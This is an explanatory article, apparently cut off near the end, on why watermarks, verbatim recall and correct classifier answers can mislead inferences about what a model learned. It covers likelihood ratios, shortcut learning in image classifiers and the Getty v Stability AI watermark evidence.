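# How surface artifacts mislead inference about what a model has actually learned

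## What can a model's output tell us about what it learned?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other media after training on a large collection of examples. Outsiders usually cannot inspect that collection, but they can inspect the output. Sometimes the output has a surface artifact, a conspicuous feature that seems to point to its source in the training data.

The image generator Stable Diffusion has produced pictures with a garbled watermark of the stock photo agency Getty Images. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that an English court treated this as a limited trade mark infringement. Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B generates a near-exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given a short snippet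 of its opening. *Some models don't identify with their official name* (2026), a survey of 102 models, reports that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, from its competitor Anthropic.

The same artifact can be excellent evidence for one kind of conclusion and worthless for another. Such artifacts can tempt us to conclude that a model was trained on the agency's pictures, that a model contains the novel, or that Moonshot copied Anthropic. These are different kinds of conclusion, though some of them may well be true.

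### Weights, tokens and sampling

A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that govern its computations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps so that the model better predicts the training data. A language model predicts the next word of a text, while an image generator like Stable Diffusion predicts the picture under added noise. After training, the developer could delete all the training data. The weights are enough to run the model, as the judge noted in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

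Training data can influence a model's output only through the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) relies on the inference that if a model reproduces a piece of its training data, the weights must encode that piece in some form, since it could not have come from anywhere else. The inference is sound, but one must still show that a given output derives from a given book, rather than from the prompt or from ordinary predictability.

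Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

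The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability that a model outputs a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, which is already rather confident, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. At 0.99 per token, the model would produce the passage about 60% of the time. To recite a long passage reliably, a model must be nearly certain of almost every token.

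A chatbot generates its name for itself the same way it generates any other text. The name doesn't come from a record of the training run, though the operator may supply it in hidden instructions that precede the conversation. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without such instructions. Their answers had the right model family but not the right tier or version.

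Researchers often check whether two texts overlap by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If every word is one token, "the dog barked at the cat" contains two 5-grams, "the dog barked at the" and "dog barked at the cat". When n is small, unrelated texts match. Increasing n reduces these false matches but misses near-duplicates, which are copies with small differences, because one changed token changes every n-gram that contains it.

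### Four claims about a model and its data

People use artifacts to support at least four claims. Each claim can be about a single item, such as a photograph or a novel, or a whole source, such as an agency's catalog.

- Membership: the item was in the training data. A copy with one comma changed teaches a model much the same thing, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a text as a member if the data contained anything within a stated distance of it.
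- Memorization: the model can reproduce the item because the item was in the training data.
- Counterfactual dependence: the model would behave differently had the item been absent from training.
- Internal representation: the weights, and the intermediate values that they produce when the model runs, encode what the model learned in some particular way, for instance as something like a stored copy.

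The word "memorization" has no settled meaning. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists more than half a dozen definitions, which differ over whether the copy must be exact, what the prompt may contain, and whether one must compare the model with another that was not trained on the text. Verbatim memorization is the narrow case in which a model completes a text word for word because that text was in its training data.

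A model can be trained on a book and still fail to reproduce it when prompted. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data. Lemley and Cooper tried the procedure that had worked for *Harry Potter*, using prompts of various lengths from the novel's opening, and got a different story each time. Another procedure might have done better, so this failure does not rule out memorization. But the generated story did include the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt. The model had evidently learned something about the book, either from the novel or from people writing about it.

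*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) directly measures how much small language models depend on a training document, by testing how much worse they predict it when it is missing from training. For an American Jewish Congress announcement typed in capitals, accuracy fell by 65 percentage points. For a templated notice about new stock options, it fell by less than 4, because the training data also contained many other notices built on the same template, and the models could learn nearly as much from those.

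A model's output can also depend on training examples that the model has not memorized. A generated photograph may match no real photograph and still have a watermark that the model learned from thousands of marked pictures.

Internal representation is the hardest of these to determine from outside the model. Lemley and Cooper stress that nobody, including a model's builders, can generally point to the bits in a model that hold a particular text, as one can with a text file on a computer. Courts have reached opposite conclusions about different models. A Munich court found a copy of song lyrics in ChatGPT, while the High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

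### The likelihood ratio

How strongly does an artifact support one of these claims? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(artifact if the claim is true) / P(artifact if the claim is false)

A ratio well above 1 favors the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a watermark turns up in a batch of generated images with probability 0.9 if the agency's pictures were in training, and with probability 0.001 if they were not. Seeing the watermark is strong evidence that they were, because it multiplies the prior odds by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The probability that the claim is true also depends on those prior odds. Somebody who gave the claim one chance in ten beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should now put the odds at 100 to 1, or about 99%, while somebody who started at one in ten thousand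 should end up at about 8%.

Even a crisp watermark is no evidence about whether one particular picture, such as a photograph of a lighthouse, was in the training data. Both sides already agree that hundreds of thousands of the agency's pictures were. The watermark appears with probability 0.9 whether or not the lighthouse was among them, because one picture makes no difference to a mark that they all share. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.

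If it isn't yet known whether the agency's pictures were in the training data, the watermark does make it more likely that the lighthouse picture was, but only by making it more likely that the developer used the agency's catalog. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a developer who uses the catalog takes a random half of it. If the probability that the developer used the catalog starts at 10%, the probability that the lighthouse picture was included starts at 5%. The watermark raises the 5% to just under 50%, and further watermarks can't raise it above 50%.

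The strength of the evidence also depends on the exact claim. "The agency's pictures were in the training data" is a weaker claim than "the developer copied them from the agency's website". If marked previews circulate so widely on blogs that the watermark would appear with probability 0.6 even if the developer never visited the website, the likelihood ratio for copying from the website falls to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

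Statistical tests for membership in the training data also often flag non-members that lie close to a real member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples but cannot reliably tell which of them was in the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) built a test on the likelihood ratio. They also argued that researchers should judge every membership test by how many members it identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Most earlier tests did poorly when this false positive rate was 0.1% or less.

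### Why vivid artifacts can be weak evidence

A striking output, such as a paragraph recited from a book, fits the explanation that the model memorized the book so well that the question can seem settled. But the strength of this evidence also depends on how likely the model would be to produce the same paragraph without having trained on the book. That probability is unknown, because nobody has observed the model without that data.

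In a deliberately extreme case, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with a public training set, to repeat passages included in the prompt. Of these, 3,000 came from its training data and 3,000 did not. The model reproduced both kinds at the same rate. Someone who tested only the training passages would have seen perfect copying, but because the likelihood ratio was 1, that copying was not evidence that the model had learned the passages in training.

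One method of testing for memorization searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a longer target sentence, and treats success as a sign that the model memorized the sentence. The method succeeds on Llama 2 13B for hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. But Cooper and colleagues found that it also succeeds for a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may still have memorized Gretzky's line, but the method's success isn't evidence that it did.

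How often a model produces an output is no better a guide to what it learned than how vivid the output is. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens word for word. They used 5,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training.

| Length of completion | Passages in training | Rate for passages not in training | Likelihood ratio |
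|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 4 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 18 |

The long completions are ten times rarer, but each is much stronger evidence. Their true ratio is even higher, because the single "false positive" behind the 0.04% turned out to be in the training data.

### Control models

The most direct way to estimate how often a model would produce an output without learning from particular data is to train a control model in the same way but leave that data out. If a control trained without a photo agency's pictures produces the agency's watermark just as often as the original model, those pictures do not explain the watermark. Testing dependence on the agency requires leaving out its whole catalog, since leaving out a single photograph of a lighthouse tests only dependence on that photograph.

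One pair of models is not enough, because two training runs can differ by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged over many. Their score for a document x is

mem(x) = average accuracy on x with x in training − average accuracy on x without it

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For each of three collections of about two million documents they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the collection. For any document, then, roughly 100 models had it in training and 300 did not, and the same 400 runs served for every document at once. These models had about 112 million weights apiece. Llama 3.1 70B has some 70 billion.

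Almost no one with a complaint could retrain a model of that size hundreds of times. This is a problem because, as *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues, someone who wants to convince a judge must show that the test has a low false positive rate, and estimating that rate normally means training new models without the data.

Cooper and colleagues use passages the model cannot have seen as the baseline, instead of a second model that was never trained on the passage being tested. The two sets of passages must differ only in whether they were in the training data, which is easy to get wrong. To match *The Hunger Games*, which was in Llama's training data, they chose *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a book in the same series by the same author that came out after the training cutoff. The newer book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".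 Llama could easily have learned those lines from other sources, so they had to remove them before they could use the book to measure how predictable unseen prose is.

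## How can a right answer rest on the wrong feature?

Correct answers can mislead people about what a model has learned, just as watermarks can. In the classic case, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans became a media sensation in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. In 1907 investigators discovered that he was reading his questioner's body language, as Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) recount in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. People could not tell from his correct answers whether he was doing arithmetic or reading faces, since either would produce them. They could tell by hiding the questioner's face, because Hans could not answer without seeing it, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

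### The horse pictures with a copyright tag

For years, researchers used the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 to compare image classifiers, programs that decide what kinds of object a picture shows. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag near the bottom edge because they came from the same horse-themed website. Apparently nobody noticed until Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared how two classifiers recognized horses.

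A Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network recognized horses in pictures almost equally well. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, summarizes the statistics of small patches of a picture and then adds up weighted evidence for each kind of object. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

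Bach and colleagues then computed relevance maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the score for "horse". Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score and works backward through the classifier's computations. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 6 and 2. In the basic version of the method, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score:

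score = R(pixel 1) + R(pixel 2) + …

The network's relevance was mainly on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on the bottom-left corner, where the tag was.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also correctly found no horse in a picture they made of a sports car on a green meadow, but it detected one after they added the tag.

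The tag can't account for the whole score of 80.45%, because four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have it. To find out what else the classifier was using, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Pictures that look quite different can have similar relevance maps if the classifier uses the same feature in all of them, so SpRAy sorts the maps into groups instead of the pictures:

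1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links indicate how many groups there are. Each fully separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero, and each nearly separate group adds one close to zero.
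4. Have a person look at each group to see what its maps have in common.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding scenery; the tag in upright pictures; and the tag in wide pictures.

SpRAy also revealed a problem in the deep network that a manual review of the maps for all 20 classes had missed. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding as evidence for "airplane", and changing the way the pictures were padded strongly affected its output.

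### Why training favors shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Researchers also use the word for the feature behind such a rule. Such a feature, like the copyright tag, predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about.

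Training adjusts a classifier to predict labels, and nothing in that process distinguishes a horse from a tag that reliably accompanies horses. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the consequences in a simplified model, where the classifier adds up evidence from several features. Assume that, for a given label, the features vary independently of each other. With enough data, a feature that points to the right label with probability p then counts for

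evidence = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right label 95% of the time, and a tag does so 98% of the time. In log-odds, the shape has a weight of 2.9 and the tag 3.9, so the classifier follows the tag whenever the two conflict. For pictures from the same source, this gives the right label more often than following the shape would.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is always right. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by many small adjustments, tends toward the rule that separates the two classes by the widest margin for a given total size of the weights. Suppose a classifier encodes shape as +1 or −1, and the more conspicuous tag as +2 or −2. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, shape alone gives a margin of 1, while the best combination of shape and tag gives √5, or about 2.2. In that combination the tag contributes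 four times as much to the output as the shape, so a misleading tag produces a wrong answer.

Deep networks are more complicated, but they also tend to pick up shortcuts that are easy to detect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained networks on pictures in which an irrelevant feature matched the label 98% of the time. They measured accuracy for each combination of label and irrelevant feature, then averaged the results. When the irrelevant feature was the brightness of the background, average accuracy was 51.1%, barely better than guessing. When it was the gender of the person in a photograph, which is much harder to detect, the average was 72.7%. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

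Developers normally test a model on examples set aside from the same source as the training data. Such a test can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Delzer and Bender demonstrated this with Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. Images from one hospital are pinker, and those from another are more purple. The researchers selected images so that the hospital matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. A classifier that used only color would therefore score about 98% on a test set selected the same way, but 50% on one that balanced hospitals and diagnoses.

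Their network scored 99.0% on 200 images selected in the same way, and 55.3% on 6,800 balanced ones. Its accuracy was 9.2% for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis. The first score was high because only four of the 200 images broke the pattern. The network got two of those four wrong and every other image right.

Delzer and Bender created this correlation deliberately, but they compare it to a real case that Zech and colleagues reported in 2018. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific markers in the images, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

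### Telling presence from reliance

Correct answers alone don't show that a model has learned the intended concept. A classifier that uses the horse and one that uses the tag will both answer "horse" on a tagged horse picture, so that answer is almost no evidence for one explanation over the other. Finding an artifact in the training data doesn't show that the model relies on it, either. Testing whether it does requires changing the artifact and keeping everything else the same.

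ImageNet is a larger example. Researchers had noticed that its pictures of cartons often had watermarks in Chinese characters, and that networks had learned the association. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested how far this association extended in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They stamped 998 pictures with seven random characters (Chinese, Latin, Hindi or digits). For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they measured how well a network's score for that class separated the stamped pictures from the originals.

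Any stamp hides part of a picture, so the other scripts serve as a control. The Chinese characters had a much larger effect. They changed the scores for "carton", but also for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with text. The classes most affected by the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable clue. The problem was worse in some networks than in others, even though all of them had trained on ImageNet. In GoogLeNet, one of the worst affected, 285 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters.

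A score that is sensitive to the wrong feature does not always change the model's final answer, but it often does. Li and colleagues (2022), cited by Bykov and colleagues, added transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images and found that performance fell by an average of 10.6%.

Researchers can also edit images to measure how much a model relies on a feature. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five chest X-ray labels and stamped the symbols on training images so that they usually matched the labels. For each label, it then used one version of the test set with the symbol on every X-ray that had the label, and another with the symbol on every X-ray that did not. A model that relied entirely on the symbol would almost always be right on the first version and wrong on the second, while one that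 ignored it would do equally well on both.

An edit that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because another feature may have made up for the missing one. Suppose that in an additive model like Alavi's, the object has a weight of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. Each weight is positive if the feature points to the right label and negative if it points to the wrong one.

| Misleading features | Total | Answer |
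|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | Right |
| Background | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | Right |
| Watermark | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | Right |
| Background and watermark | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | Wrong |

The background and watermark together outweigh the object in the classifier's decision. Reversing one feature at a time would not change the answer, so someone who tested the classifier that way might conclude that it was using the object.

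For the same reason, the deep network's success on a horse picture without its tag shows only that it did not need the tag for that picture. It could still have learned something from tags, though it may have had less opportunity than the Fisher vector classifier, because it trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC and the classifier trained on the 2007 edition. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes another deep network, trained on the 2007 edition, whose relevance map for a horse picture did highlight the tag.

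Editing a picture reveals which features a trained model uses. To find out whether particular training examples taught the model to use those features, researchers need to train a control model without those examples.

### Can relevance maps mislead?

A relevance map is an estimate of what a classifier is using, and the method that produces it can be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, which means those maps couldn't reveal what the networks had learned.

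Layer-wise relevance propagation may put relevance in the wrong places even if the relevances add up to the classifier's score. Different rules for dividing the relevance give different maps. For the Fisher vector classifier, Bach and colleagues chose a rule under which the relevances don't quite add up to the score, because its maps did best in their tests. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for the two classifiers, so some of the difference between the maps could come from the rules.

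People can also manipulate the maps. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can alter a model to make its maps arbitrary without changing its predictions. This matters most when the developer has a stake in what the maps show, as in a lawsuit. Slight changes to the input picture can also manipulate a map. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial remedy for this, a method that separates the original map from the manipulated part.

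The main reply is that one can test the maps. Bach and colleagues scrambled regions of pictures one after another, starting with the most relevant according to the map. The classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order. The maps therefore contained information about what the classifier was using, although random order is a weak baseline.

The case against the Fisher vector classifier doesn't depend on the maps being reliable in general. The researchers used the maps to find the tag, but the edited pictures of the horse and the car would be just as convincing if someone had found it by chance.

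### Finding and correcting shortcuts

Delzer and Bender compared methods for finding and correcting shortcuts on nine versions of five datasets. They deliberately made the task hard by limiting eight of the nine versions to 1,000 pictures for training and validation, only 10 or 20 of which belonged to the rare groups where the shortcut fails.

SpRAy produced usable results for five of the nine. It did very well when the shortcut was the brightness of the background, and failed when it was gender. It also struggled with a watermark, even though a watermark had been the example used to showcase it. Every face in that test had a watermark, which was usually bolder if the person was smiling. Of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy classed as having a bold watermark, only 20% had one. On one version of the tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared in some of them, and missed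 the difference in color.

Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries between groups by hand. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have got the same results.

They also tested five ways of correcting a network that had learned a shortcut, including these three:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
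- Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut, and retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits pictures until the network's answer changes. A teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.

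The table shows average accuracy across all combinations of label and shortcut, for the versions in which the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time. DFR and RR-ClArC had correct information about which pictures contained the shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
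| Smiling | Boldness of watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Metastases | Color of hospital's images | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |

CFKD was the best method on six of the nine versions. However, it needs a teacher that gives reliable answers, and here the teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. CFKD also failed on another version of the tissue images, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The other methods generally did worse when they had to rely on SpRAy's groups. Choosing their settings was also unreliable because the validation sets typically had only two pictures from each rare group.

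Correcting one shortcut can make a model more vulnerable to another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. In the additive example above, the classifier gets a picture right when only the background is misleading, because the watermark offsets it. If retraining removes the classifier's reliance on the watermark, the total falls from 1 to 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer becomes wrong. When both features are misleading, the same retraining raises the total from −3 to −1, but the answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in the simplified model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as retraining corrects more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups can fall.

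Retraining on edited pictures also requires accurate edits. If an edit meant to change only the background also replaces the object, but the label stays the same, the classifier learns to ignore the object. In one of Alavi's simulations, with 1,000 otherwise noise-free examples, a single bad edit reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. On two standard benchmarks, Alavi's correction method, PEEL, beat methods given labels for which pictures contain the shortcut, but it did so by choosing from a library of exact edits. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

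## What does a stock-photo watermark in a generated image show?

Classifiers can learn to use a watermark as a clue, as one did with the tag on the horse pictures, and image generators can learn to draw one. A Getty Images watermark on a generated picture is strong evidence that pictures with Getty's mark were in the training data. People often conclude more than this, either that the picture is a copy of a Getty photograph or that the developer took pictures from Getty's website. But the mark is poor evidence of a copy, and the marked pictures could have got into the training data by several routes.

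### How a diffusion model learns a watermark

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. Training repeats the same few steps a great many times:

1. Take a picture x and its caption from the training data.
2. Add random noise: y = x + σz, where z is the noise and σ sets its strength.
3. Have the network guess x from y and the caption.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the guess and x.

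Stable Diffusion does the same with compressed versions of the pictures. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the clean picture, moves a small way toward that prediction, and repeats the last two steps.

The guess with the lowest average squared error is an average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind y, weighted by how probable each of them is, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*:

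best guess = E[x | y]

This explains how a watermark can get into a new picture. Suppose 30% of the training pictures captioned "news photo" have the same gray banner in the same place. When y is almost pure noise, the best guess is close to the average of all news photos. The different scenes blur together in that average, but the banner appears at 30% strength because it is always the same and in the same place.

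Now suppose the noise looks a little like a banner, so that it is four times as likely with a banner underneath as without one. The odds of a banner rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%, and the banner appears in the next guess at 63% strength. The program moves the picture toward that guess, which makes it look more like a picture with a banner. With different starting noise, the banner fades instead. A perfect model would end up with a banner in about 30% of its news photos.

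Training also favors the banner over any single scene. An adjustment that helps the network draw the banner reduces its error on every watermarked picture, while one that helps only with a particular photograph of a lighthouse reduces its error only on that photograph. Because the banner looks the same whatever it covers, the network can learn it separately from the scenes.

The watermark can therefore appear on a scene that no one photographed. Joanna Smith's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) reproduces several examples. Stable Diffusion 2.1 put a blurred Getty mark on an alien landscape, and version 1.5 put one on a "news photo" of Donald Trump behind bars.

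Getty's technical expert, Hany Farid, and Stability's, Thomas Brox, agreed on this explanation. They said the model had probably needed a varied set of watermarked pictures and captions. If it had trained on many copies of a single watermarked picture, it would have memorized the whole picture and not just the watermark.

### Which versions produced the marks?

Stability admitted that some of Getty's pictures were in the training data, so the watermarks weren't needed to prove it. The dispute was over trade marks, and Getty had to show that each version of Stable Diffusion had probably produced at least one picture with a Getty mark, and at least one with the mark of its iStock brand, for a user in the United Kingdom. Evidence about one version did not settle the question for the others, because Stability had trained its models on different selections of pictures with different filters.

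Getty's side tested captions copied from its websites, ChatGPT rewordings of those captions, and prompts invented by a solicitor. Versions 1.2 to 2.1 all produced Getty watermarks. Adding "news photo" to a prompt sometimes produced a Getty watermark, and in versions 1.2 to 1.4 adding "vector art" sometimes produced an iStock one. The later versions, XL and 1.6, produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts, though four watermarked images appeared in a separate set of experiments.

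Stability's side took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of real users' prompts and made 4,000 pictures with each of four versions. None had a watermark. This isn't strong evidence that watermarks hardly ever appear, because if one picture in 10,000 had one, a sample of 4,000 independent pictures would still contain none about two-thirds of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 170 million pictures that users of Stability's DreamStudio service had reportedly made by October 2022 would include 17,000 with watermarks.

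The experts thought that Getty's prompts probably made the marks seem more common than they were, and that Stability's probably made them seem less common. Smith concluded that neither side's experiments could establish how likely a mark was to appear.

She also rejected most of Getty's prompts as unrepresentative. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the later versions, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and it was "a flower in the middle of the desert". But she accepted "news photo" and "vector art", because real users had typed both. Her findings about ordinary use in the United Kingdom were:

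| Version | Getty mark | iStock mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Probably appeared | Probably appeared |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Probably appeared | No evidence |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence | No evidence |

A contrived prompt weakens a trade mark claim more than it weakens an inference about training. The resulting image is little evidence of what ordinary users see, but the network must still have learned the watermark from somewhere. Smith gave the four watermarked images from XL and 1.6 no weight as evidence of ordinary use, though she thought they supported the experts' view that some watermarked images had got through Stability's filters.

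The absence of watermarks in generated images is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on an agency's photographs. A filter that removes watermarked pictures from the training data doesn't remove unmarked copies of the agency's photographs, and Getty's paying customers receive copies without a watermark. Stability did not contest that 17 particular Getty works were used to train XL.

### Pictures found "in the wild"

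Getty also collected watermarked images that members of the public had generated and either posted or sent in. These avoid the problem of contrived prompts, but often nobody knew which model had produced them. Smith went through them one at a time.

She accepted several pictures that version 2.1 had generated from ordinary prompts. One user had asked for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom and reported that about half of the results had something like Getty's gray stamp. She also accepted a picture of a factory in the style of "vector art", posted on August 27, 2022 with an iStock mark. Its user hadn't named a version, but the date suggested it came from the first series.

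A picture dated one day later did not qualify. The user who sent it to Getty had complained about "AI systems like Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney", and any of the three might have made it, since the Getty watermark didn't show which model was used.

Smith rejected the only such picture attributed to XL, of a steampunk musician, because it dated from March 4, 2023, more than a month before Stability released any version of XL to the public. Stability's staff discussed the picture while they were still removing watermarked pictures from the training data. She attributed the watermark to an unfinished model, which had different weights from the version users later received.

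None of the accepted pictures was known to come from the United Kingdom. Smith considered them relevant anyway, since there was no reason to think the model worked differently there.

### From marks back to pictures

Smith declined to rule on how many Getty pictures Stability had used, partly because Getty had dropped the claims for which the number mattered most by the end of the trial, and partly because checking who owned the rights to each work would have been impractical. She also thought the evidence was inadequate. Stability admitted that one list of links from which it drew its training pictures included about 12.3 million of Getty's, but nobody could say how many of those remained after filtering. Getty also had no evidence of how the number of watermarked training pictures relates to the number of watermarked outputs.

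How often a watermark appears depends heavily on the prompt, so one cannot use its frequency to work out how many watermarked pictures were in the training data. One user reported an iStock mark on well over half of the results from a single prompt, while a Stability employee testing architectural pictures saw a mark like Getty's in about one in 20 to 25.

A watermark also doesn't show who copied the picture from the agency. When Stability's staff discussed the steampunk musician, one of them called its Getty watermark a fluke, because they had already removed Getty's pictures, and blamed people who had copied Getty images to Pinterest. This was a guess in an internal chat, but it is plausible because reposted pictures keep their watermarks.

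The case has since gone to appeal on a point that does not depend on the watermarks. Smith had held that Stable Diffusion is not an "infringing copy" of Getty's works because it does not store them. Getty argues that the term does not require an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*. Smith allowed Getty to appeal on this question but refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. In 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability had infringed its copyright in the United Kingdom, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes.

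### ModelScope and the Shutterstock mark

A watermark can also lead to the right dataset. In March 2023, Alibaba's ModelScope platform released a model that generates short videos from text. Many of its clips had the watermark of the stock agency Shutterstock across the middle, often clearly legible.

The developers listed WebVid among their training data. It is a collection of about ten million captioned clips, which researchers at the University of Oxford built from stock footage previews on the web. Those previews carried Shutterstock's mark. The other listed datasets, LAION-5B and ImageNet, consist of still pictures. The explanation therefore fits well. If nearly every training video has the same mark in the same place, even a perfect model will put it on nearly every video it generates.

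The watermark correctly pointed to Shutterstock, but only the developers' list established that the clips had come through WebVid. Someone with only the watermark might have concluded that Alibaba had collected the clips directly from Shutterstock's website.

### Garbled signatures

In late 2022 the app Lensa, which used Stable Diffusion, became popular for turning selfies into painted portraits. Some of the portraits had a scrawl in a bottom corner, where a painter would sign. The artist Lauryn Ipsum posted a collection of these portraits and described the scrawls as the remains of signatures by artists whose work had been stolen.

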